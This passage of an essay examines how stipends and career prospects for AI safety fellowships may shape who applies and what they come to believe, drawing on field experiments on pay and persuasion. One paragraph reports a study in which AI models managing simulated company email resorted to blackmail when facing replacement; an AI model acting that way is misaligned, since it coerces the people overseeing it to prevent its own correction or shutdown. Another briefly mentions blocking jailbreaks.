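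Anthropic's program has also spread beyond safety. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, described five tracks, including AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results), and economics and policy. In January Anthropic had described the program as a way to accelerate AI safety research and develop researchers. Later in the year, a University of Chicago listing for graduate students described it as a program for "AI research and engineering talent". Better reinforcement learning can make a model safer, more capable or both, so a fellow on that track need not think of the work as safety research.

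The change is clearest for philosophers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety offered them $60,000 for seven months to examine and criticize ideas about AI risk. Anthropic's advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers $100,000–167,000 for four months starting in January 2027, or about three to five times as much per month. The program is open to experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who will test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own fields. Applicants must be excited about AI's potential to reason well about hard questions, and the listed qualifications do not mention catastrophic risk. Anthropic does not present this as a safety fellowship, though it includes AI safety among the subjects it wants Claude to reason well about. Philosophers who could do either kind of work now have a strong financial reason to teach Claude to handle hard cases in ethics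 rather than write about whether AI will seek power.

### The case for recruiting widely

Anthropic argued at the launch that AI safety needed more people, and that many talented engineers and researchers were interested but did not know how to move into the field. Its staff had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and had found that they could speed up safety research by supporting capable people, whatever their experience. Anthropic also wanted more varied perspectives, and welcomed newcomers and people with a safety background equally, provided they had exceptional technical ability and a genuine interest in making AI safe and beneficial.

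In late 2026, Anthropic made a similar appeal to professors, company founders and experienced engineers with a new residency. It offered the equivalent of $350,000–500,000 a year, lasted between six weeks and six months, and did not require a background in machine learning. Anthropic pointed out that many of its senior researchers had started as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists.

The fellows' output supports the claim that newcomers can do the research. More than 80% of an early cohort produced papers, and over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship. The overall figure may be lower because recent fellows have had less time to publish. Output is weaker evidence about motives, because a fellow who mainly wants a job also has reason to write a good paper.

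ML Safety Scholars had also welcomed beginners, but most people who found it in 2022 were already in effective altruist circles. Anthropic's fellowship reaches a much wider public. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to students from an engineering school's careers office, applicants needed strong Python programming and an interest in reducing potentially catastrophic consequences of AI, but no doctorate, publications or machine learning experience. Rumage presented the fellowship as a chance to break into one of the most sought-after parts of the technology industry. Tom, who joined a reading group because of a poster, would be much more likely to see this offer than a post on the EA Forum.

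The credential would still be useful to a fellow who lost interest in safety. Four months of research at Anthropic would impress almost any technology company, while a year running an effective altruist group means little to most employers. Even within the movement, people advertise these fellowships partly as career moves. *Safety Fellowship*, a listing for OpenAI's program on an effective altruism job board, lists both direct impact and building career capital as reasons to apply.

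### What applications and later careers reveal

cleverhack cites a May 2026 estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, compared with 3–10% at other selective full-time programs. With so many applicants, Anthropic can require both ability and concern about AI. But applicants can read the criteria too, and the competition gives them a reason to sound concerned.

The number of applicants doesn't show what attracted them. Some probably wanted the money, others the mentors or the chance of a job, and one person could easily want all three. Anthropic's increase in its stipend from $2,100 to $3,850 a week might have provided evidence about the effect of pay, as MATS's cut did, but Anthropic does not seem to have published the number of applicants at each rate. It had also become far better known by the time it paid the higher rate, which could itself have attracted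 more applicants.

Neither company seems to have published a survey of its fellows' motives, or of their views on AI risk before and after the program. Most of Anthropic's fellows do not end up working there, so a survey could compare them with those who do. If the prospect of a job had made fellows trust the company more, those who got no offer should lose some of that trust over the next year or two. If they stayed as trusting as the fellows who were hired, the prospect of a job would be a less likely explanation for their trust. Rejected fellows could also come to distrust Anthropic out of disappointment, so the survey would need questions about AI companies in general as well as about Anthropic.

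There is also little information about careers. *Where do AI safety fellows go* introduces a dataset of more than 600 people who completed AI safety fellowships. It leaves other researchers to find out how many still work in safety after one, two or three years, which programs send fellows to which AI companies, and what the fellows would have done otherwise. Anthropic reports that it has helped many fellows move into safety work at other organizations, but it doesn't say how many, or how many fellows went into general AI development.

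Safety work and development are hard to separate inside a company. One of Anthropic's fellows devised a quick way to block new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic called the method a key component of the safeguards it required before releasing models that might help people do serious harm. The fellow's work made those releases safer, and it may also have helped them go ahead. Someone could have been glad to do this work whether they wanted more powerful models on the market or feared them.

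Some researchers were clearly concerned about AI long before an AI company paid them. Joseph Carlsmith, whose essay on power-seeking AI was set reading for ML Safety Scholars, had worked at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019, largely on how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to a job helping to design Claude's character. Anthropic's money can't have caused Carlsmith's concern about AI, since the company didn't exist when Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy. It may still affect what a researcher in this position says in public. Carlsmith showed the announcement to the communications staff of both organizations before publishing it, but stressed that its views were personal.

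### Criticizing the paymaster

Critics of OpenAI's fellowship have worried less about careerists than that the company might be using it to replace its own safety staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced it hours after the New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February. The Next Web questioned whether outside researchers could meaningfully replace safety staff. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) added that fellows in such programs usually have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI had not explained how their findings would affect its decisions. On this view, the company can benefit even if fellows don't soften their criticism, because it can take credit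 for funding their research and then ignore it.

Anthropic's fellows have published some alarming results. In one project, they put 16 leading models, including Anthropic's own, in charge of email at simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some resorted to blackmail. Anthropic advertises this study to new applicants, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted only reassurance. But evidence that AI models can be dangerous also shows a need for good safety researchers, many of whom Anthropic employs. Fellows choose from projects proposed by Anthropic's mentors, who are less likely to suggest studying whether the company should exist.

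Employees may also have reason to withhold criticism because they depend on the company for their salary. If an AI company fires a safety researcher and gives only a vague reason, colleagues who don't know what the researcher did can't be sure what is safe to say, so some may stop raising objections even if the dismissal was fair.

A researcher who keeps quiet about a doubt still has it, unlike one who has been persuaded by money. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, because neither criticizes the company.

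OpenAI's fellows lack access to its internal systems, so they have fewer secrets to mishandle than its employees do, but they also know less about anything that might be going wrong. They may need a reference from their mentors by February.

Researchers can criticize their employer more easily when they have another one to go to. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's superalignment team, wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and by January 2026 Anthropic was listing Leike among its fellows' potential mentors. A researcher who thinks one company is careless can move to a rival, but one who concludes that no company should be building these AI systems has to look for work outside these companies, where the fellowships pay at most half as much.

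## Experiments on pay, recruitment and belief in other fields

AI safety programs have not published comparisons of their participants with similar people who missed the program or took it unpaid. Economists and psychologists have made such comparisons among health workers, teachers, judges and students. None of these studies concerns AI, and most measure how much people care about helping others or how well they do a job. But they show how pay can change who applies, and whether a program or a payment can change what people think.

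### Higher pay and the people it attracts

In 2011 Mexico's federal government recruited 350 agents to find out which public services residents lacked in poor and often violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied the recruitment drive, which randomly assigned a wage to each of 106 recruitment sites. The job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, at 65 sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41. A total of 2,254 people took a three-hour exam that measured their intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

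The higher wage attracted more capable people. They scored half a point higher on a 12-point intelligence test than the other applicants, and had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last jobs, compared with the others' 3,480. The better-paid sites also drew about 26% more applicants, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Many employers worry that better pay brings in people who care less about the work. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign of this in applicants' stated attitudes, where those offered more money scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. But 51% of them reported doing charity work in the past year, compared with 61% of those offered the lower wage, and the two groups were about equally likely to have volunteered. Applicants who badly wanted the better-paid job also had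 more reason to sound public-spirited. The economists looked for exaggeration and didn't find it, and every applicant had signed an honor code. Still, AI safety programs that judge motivation from an application form also give applicants a reason to exaggerate it.

The Mexican advertisements described the job without mentioning the wage. Callers learned the wage from a telephone operator after registering, so most were interested in the job before they knew what it paid (some then told friends, who came to the exam without registering). Tom, the invented student who had never thought about AI risk, responded to a poster that offered money from the start. The Mexican results are therefore better evidence about whether a higher stipend puts off keen people than about who would answer Tom's poster.

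An experiment in Uganda resembled the poster more closely. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, worked with BRAC, a large nonprofit that was hiring women as part-time health promoters. Promoters visit households to give health advice and check on pregnant women, and earn a profit by selling products such as soap and painkillers. The job was new to the villages, so candidates had to guess what it would be like. Because promoters' earnings varied widely, Deserranno could advertise the same job with different true figures. One leaflet gave the most a promoter earned in a month, 200,000 shillings (about $59). The others gave the average, 30,000, or the minimum, 7,000.

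In 315 village groups, 4,863 women saw one of the leaflets and then told a recruiter in private whether they wanted to apply. *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that higher advertised earnings increased the number of applicants by 36%. But women who had already volunteered in health care became less likely to apply, while those who had never done so became more likely to.

A second experiment helps to explain why. Another 6,845 women saw the same leaflets but answered questions about the job instead of applying. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 40% of the comparison group thought the job put making money ahead of helping the community. The leaflet with the highest figure raised this by seven percentage points. Deserranno's *Does higher pay attract better applicants?*, which describes an earlier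 version of the study, reports that the leaflet did not make women expect longer hours or harder tasks. Some of the women who most wanted to help took the pay as a sign of what the job was like and decided it was wrong for them.

BRAC did worse with the recruits who had seen the high figure. After two years they were 14 percentage points, or 72%, more likely to have quit than those who had seen the low one, which implies dropout rates of about 33% and 19%. Recruits who had seen the low figure also did more checks on mothers before and after birth. Some women may have quit out of disappointment, because they had read about 200,000 shillings and were likely to earn far less. But Deserranno also found that recruits who gave more to a health charity when offered the chance were less likely to leave, which suggests that different leaflets had attracted different people. BRAC now emphasizes that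 promoters are volunteers and plays down the earnings.

### Advertising a career

For most AI safety programs, the hope of a job is a bigger inducement than the stipend. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on the effect of career prospects. Zambia's government had created a new job in rural health care and wanted two community health assistants in each of 167 communities. Posters in some districts advertised the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and to rise to nurse or doctor. Posters in the other districts read "Want to serve your community?" Neither version mentioned pay, and the application requirements were the same.

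The career poster attracted applicants who were on average more talented and less concerned with helping others. But the hiring panels mostly chose the ablest candidates, and among these the two groups were equally public-spirited. Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to the applicants' other options. A talented person usually has better options than a rural health post, so one who applies anyway probably cares a good deal about the work, whereas a less talented person may apply because it is the best job available.

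The people hired through the career poster also made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of children under five who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

To rule out the possibility that recruits worked harder simply because they hoped for promotion, Ashraf and colleagues gave everyone the same information about careers as soon as they joined, then trained them together for a year. Recruits from the two kinds of district disagreed before the training about how much the career benefits mattered, but agreed by the end. The later difference in their work must therefore have come mainly from who had applied.

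Few of the health assistants went on to have the career advertised on the poster. By 2019, only five of the original 307 had applied for higher professional training, and three had won places. The prospect of that career had still changed who applied. Likewise, the hope of a research job may be why a student joins an AI safety course, even if the student never gets one.

### Why the results differ

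On average, motivation didn't fall in Mexico but did in Uganda and Zambia, though in Zambia it didn't fall among the people who got the job. These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. The higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, while the highest earnings figure in Uganda was nearly 29 times the lowest. People in Uganda could also infer more about the job from the pay. A modest raise in a government salary gives people little information about what the work involves, but they may take a large profit from selling soap as a sign that the job is mainly to sell soap.

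How employers chose among applicants also mattered. BRAC had about two or three candidates for each vacancy and could not turn away many who were less committed. Zambia's panels strongly preferred talented applicants, which happened to screen out the less public-spirited ones. According to Ashraf and colleagues' theory, choosing at random from the same applicants might have produced more able but less public-spirited recruits.

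Populations may also differ in how ability relates to public spirit. In a simple model by Dal Bó and colleagues, a higher wage attracts abler people but lowers applicants' average public spirit if the two traits are unrelated. If abler people also tend to be more public-spirited, a higher wage can raise both. So even a perfect experiment in Mexico would not show how a stipend affects machine learning students, whose ability may have little to do with how much they worry about catastrophe.

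Penn EA's $500 reading group was more like the Ugandan case. Most students were unfamiliar with the course, and some asked why anyone would pay them to learn about effective altruism. Someone who already wanted to do good might have taken the money as a sign that the group was selling something, and stayed away. Nobody at Penn would have noticed, because students put off by the stipend would not have filled in a survey.

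As in the Zambian case, MATS and the companies' fellowships can reject more than nine applicants in ten. If the best applicants are committed, it matters little that many others applied for the money or the credential. But the best applicants' commitment depends on able people giving up something better to join, as they did in Zambia. A programmer who joins MATS for about $30 an hour usually does. At Anthropic's $3,850 a week, with a good chance of a job afterwards, a talented researcher with no interest in safety might also apply, and selecting for talent would not keep that person out.

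None of the three experiments tested whether money attracts people who later accept a disputed claim. Health workers don't need to be persuaded that children catch malaria, but someone can be generous, able and keen to help and still find an AI catastrophe far-fetched. The results are therefore much more relevant to whom money attracts than to what those people come to believe.

### A two-stage experiment

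When a paid group behaves differently from an unpaid one, the pay may have attracted different people, or it may have changed how the same people behaved. Ashraf and colleagues separated the two by giving all their recruits the same information after hiring. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, went further and measured both effects in one experiment, with primary school teachers in Rwanda. It worked as follows:

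1. They divided teaching jobs into 18 local labor markets and randomly assigned the contracts that each would advertise. Under one contract, the teachers whose pupils did best compared with similar pupils would get a bonus. Under the other, every teacher would get the same fixed sum.
2. Teachers decided whether to apply, knowing only the contract advertised in their market.
3. Once the new teachers were in their posts, the researchers randomly assigned a contract to each school. Some teachers who had applied for fixed pay now had performance pay, and the reverse. The change was a surprise, and the researchers arranged it so that teachers had no reason to refuse.
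4. They then measured how much the pupils learned.

Teachers who applied for the same contract should be the same kind of people, so if they worked under different contracts, any difference in their pupils' results comes from the pay. When teachers applied for different contracts but worked under the same one, they had the same incentives, so a difference comes from who applied. The switch had to be a surprise, because teachers who expected it would have taken it into account when they applied, and the advertised contract would no longer have sorted them.

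By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations by changing how teachers worked. Its effect on who became a teacher added about 0.04, for a total of 0.20. The selection effect is less certain because it was estimated by comparing 18 labor markets, which is less precise than comparing many schools. Still, it is evidence against the fear that performance pay would attract worse teachers.

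We can learn little about AI safety from the figures themselves. Rwanda's bonuses rewarded results, whereas a stipend is normally the same for everyone who finishes, and pupils' test scores don't measure their teachers' opinions. But a university group could copy the design. It could advertise a course on AI risk as unpaid on some randomly chosen campuses and with a $500 stipend on others. Before the first reading, it could tell half of those on the unpaid course that they would get $500 after all. It couldn't fairly withdraw the stipend from people who had been promised one, so there would be three groups instead of four. The table gives invented results.

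| Course advertised as | Payment received | Share convinced at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | None | 70% |
| Unpaid | $500, by surprise | 74% |
| Paid | $500 | 62% |

The payment made students four percentage points more likely to be convinced, but the people attracted by the advertised stipend were 12 points less likely to be. Comparing only the first and last groups, as an ordinary comparison of paid and unpaid courses would, mixes the two effects and wrongly suggests that pay made students eight points less likely to be convinced.

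A survey at the start would also show how many people in each group were already convinced. The organizers would have to account for gratitude, since an unexpected gift of $500 may please people more than a stipend they were counting on.

The same method would work for career prospects. Suppose a course says nothing about jobs in its advertisements. In the first week, a random half of its discussion groups learn that the organizers will recommend the best participants for paid research posts. Daniel, the invented student who wanted a grant, would have a recommendation to hope for only if he were in one of those groups. If students in those groups became more worried about AI than the rest, the prospect of a job would be the likely reason. It would be best to ask students about their views anonymously, and again a year later, because some might only be saying what they thought a recommender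 wanted to hear.

### Judges on an economics course

Between 1976 and 1999, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges gave an intensive course in economics to almost half of the federal judges in the United States. Like an AI safety program, it taught a contested way of thinking, and the judges' expenses were paid. The institute was part of the law and economics movement, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. Naidu and Ash (2018), in *As if the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, trace the movement's origins to conservative foundations and political entrepreneurs.

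*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended an economics course, using published opinions from the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentences from the district courts. After the course, judges used more of the language of economics. They also ruled against regulatory agencies more often, were more lenient on antitrust and gave more conservative decisions in economic cases. In criminal cases, they imposed more and longer sentences.

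In a simple before-and-after comparison, a general drift in the courts could have looked like an effect of the course. Comparing judges with one another helps separate the two. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who take the course rule against agencies in 40% of cases beforehand and 50% afterwards, while judges who have not yet attended go from 42% to 46% over the same years. Four points of the first group's ten-point rise would probably have happened anyway, which leaves six attributable to the course.

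This reasoning would fail if judges signed up just as they were becoming more conservative. Ash and colleagues think such selection was limited. The course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and regularly had more applicants than places. It admitted judges in the order they applied, so the date a judge attended depended partly on the queue.

The judges' rulings are good evidence that a short course can change what experienced, intelligent people do. The judges had studied law for years and were used to hearing clever arguments on both sides. Their rulings had consequences, so they are more convincing evidence than answers on a feedback form. Federal judges normally hold office for life and didn't need the organizers to find them a job, so the hope of being hired probably didn't change their decisions.

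The judges' rulings may have changed because of the arguments, the company of other judges or gratitude for a pleasant trip. All the judges who attended got the same hospitality, so we can't tell what would have happened if they had paid their own way. The change in their rulings also doesn't show that the lessons were right, just as a rise in concern after an AI safety course doesn't show that AI is dangerous. A funder with a strong point of view can influence a course by choosing what it teaches, without pressuring the people who take it.

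AI safety courses could easily use this method. If a course has more applicants than places, the organizers could draw lots for who starts in March and who starts in June, then survey both groups in May. Everyone would eventually take the course. A new model or an alarming news story in April would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison the way ChatGPT distorts almost any comparison between courses in 2022 and 2023. Students in the June group might read ahead, which would make the course look a little less persuasive than it was.

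### Just above and just below the cut-off

A program that selects the best applicants can't assign places at random among all of them, but it can still learn from those it narrowly rejected. In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) used this method to study whether Teach For America, which places high-achieving college graduates as teachers in low-income communities for two years, changed how participants saw inequality.

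Mo and Conn used a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants whose selection scores were just above the cut-off for admission with those whose scores were just below it. These two groups are much alike, so a sudden jump in opinions at the cut-off is probably due to the program. Comparing the program's teachers with the general public would not have isolated its effect, because people who sign up to teach poor children already differ from those who don't. Comparing them with all rejected applicants would have been better but still unfair, since the program doesn't reject people at random.

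In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn found that taking part in Teach For America moved advantaged graduates' beliefs closer to those of disadvantaged Americans. Participants became more inclined to see the economic and political system as unfair, and less inclined to blame poor people for being poor. More than 380,000 people applied to the program in the years that the study covers. According to the paper's appendix, Mo and Conn concentrated on 120,417 finalists. Over 32,000 people answered their survey.

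Applicants to Teach For America presumably cared about inequality already, and the program still changed their views. Likewise, MATS could have changed its participants' views even if most applicants were worried about AI before they arrived. But teachers spend two years in a classroom and see for themselves how their pupils live. MATS participants spend ten weeks on reading and research, and because they can't observe a future AI catastrophe, they have to rely more on arguments and on one another.

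The comparison measures the combined effect of everything that came with the program, including the salary, the colleagues and the work, so it can't isolate the effect of the pay. It also applies only to people near the cut-off. A strong applicant with years of experience in AI safety might hardly change at all, and someone like Tom would be too far below the cut-off for the result to apply to him.

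Some applicants who clear a cut-off turn down the place, and some who miss it get in elsewhere. Suppose 80% of those just above the line attend an AI safety program, and so do 10% of those just below it. If the first group is seven percentage points more likely to hold the AI risk view, attending must have raised that likelihood by about 10 points, because the cut-off changed attendance for only 70% of people. This correction would matter for MATS, since rejected applicants often reapply or join a similar fellowship.

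Small numbers would be a greater difficulty. Mo and Conn had tens of thousands of replies, while MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If a program surveyed 60 people on each side of its cut-off, and half of those below it held the AI risk view, the share above it would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Combining five rounds would reduce this to about eight. Asking people for a probability of catastrophe, rather than a yes or no, would also help. Rejected applicants might also be less willing to reply, or come to doubt the importance of work they had not been allowed to do.

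### One dollar and twenty dollars

These studies don't show whether payment itself can persuade people. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), a small payment changed students' reported attitudes more than a large one did. The students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board a quarter of a turn at a time. The experimenters then offered some of them $1 or $20 (roughly $11 or $220 in today's money) to tell the next participant, who was actually an accomplice, that the tasks had been enjoyable.

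Afterwards an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The results below are averages for 20 students in each group.

| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told nobody the tasks were enjoyable | −0.45 |
| Said so for $1 | +1.35 |
| Said so for $20 | −0.05 |

The two psychologists explained the result by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. A student who called a boring task enjoyable for $1 lacks the obvious excuse that $20 would provide and can't take the words back, so the easiest way to remove the conflict is to decide that the task wasn't so bad. A rival explanation, which doesn't involve discomfort, is that people may work out what they think partly by looking at what they did. Someone who praised a task for almost nothing can reasonably conclude that they must have liked it.

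Students who received the large payment rated the tasks slightly higher on average than the group that had told nobody anything, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The experiment therefore suggests that a large reward leaves opinions roughly unchanged rather than making them more negative.

Festinger and Carlsmith paid students to say something they didn't believe, while a reading group pays people for their time and lets them say what they like. A skeptic who reads about AI risk for $500 and remains a skeptic has done nothing that conflicts with that opinion, so there is little dissonance for a payment of any size to increase or reduce. The experiment therefore doesn't show that generous stipends are safe.

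The $20 also didn't depend on what the students privately thought of the pegs. Daniel's case is different because he expects the reward to go to people who believe. Motivated reasoning of this kind should increase with the size of the reward, the opposite of what happened in 1959. Both effects can be real, because one involves payment for something a person has already said and the other involves a reward that still depends on what the person comes to think.

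Dissonance is more relevant to people whose role requires them to speak for a view. Suppose a student organizer privately doubts AI risk but spends ten hours a week telling newcomers how serious it is. The organizer can think of this as a job at $35 an hour, but has less of an excuse at $15 or as a volunteer, and so has more reason to settle the doubts in favor of what they keep saying. Cutting organizers' pay might therefore make pretending less attractive and self-persuasion more common. This possible drawback would apply only to organizers who doubted what they were saying. The former Columbia president who proposed the lower rate was worried about motivation and waste.

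For the same reason, an unpaid course may not be a neutral baseline for judging a paid one. A student who has given up eight evenings without pay may want to believe they were worth it, and can do so by finding the ideas important. A paid student can instead cite the money as the reason for attending.

### The 2024 replication

All of this relies on an effect that has turned out to be less well established than textbooks suggested. Instead of paying people to lie, later researchers often asked them to write an essay arguing for something they opposed, and made some of them feel free to refuse. The theory predicts that people who feel free will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had to write it.

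Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led a test of this version in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after being reminded that they were free to decline. A second group wrote the same kind of essay without the reminder, and a third wrote about something neutral.

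Feeling free to refuse made no significant difference to attitudes, so the central prediction failed. But people who had argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the view they had defended than people who wrote the neutral essay did. Perhaps they persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, or wanted to seem consistent.

The study did not vary payment, so it can't show whether paying $1 would still change attitudes more than paying $20. But it weakens the theory used to explain the 1959 result, which came from only 20 students per group. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024), written by some of the researchers who ran the replication, calls it a "constructive replication", meaning that it deliberately did not copy the earlier experiment in every detail. Defenders of dissonance can therefore argue that some change in the procedure weakened the effect. Chance is an unlikely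 explanation, though, because the study had nearly 5,000 participants.

The replication found no effect of choice, but the effect of writing the essay may matter more for AI safety programs. Halfway through MATS, scholars had to describe a threat from AI and explain how their research would help prevent it. The replication suggests that writing such a plan could move a doubtful scholar a little toward the view in it, even if no grant depended on the result. But the replication's essays were short and their writers had little at stake. A researcher who has thought about AI for years may be much harder to move.

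A program could test whether its writing assignments change participants' opinions by asking a random half to write the best case that AI will not cause a catastrophe, and the other half to write the best case that it will. If the two halves ended up with different opinions, some of the change that programs attribute to their readings would be due to what they ask people to write. Swapping the assignments a week later would give everyone practice arguing both sides.
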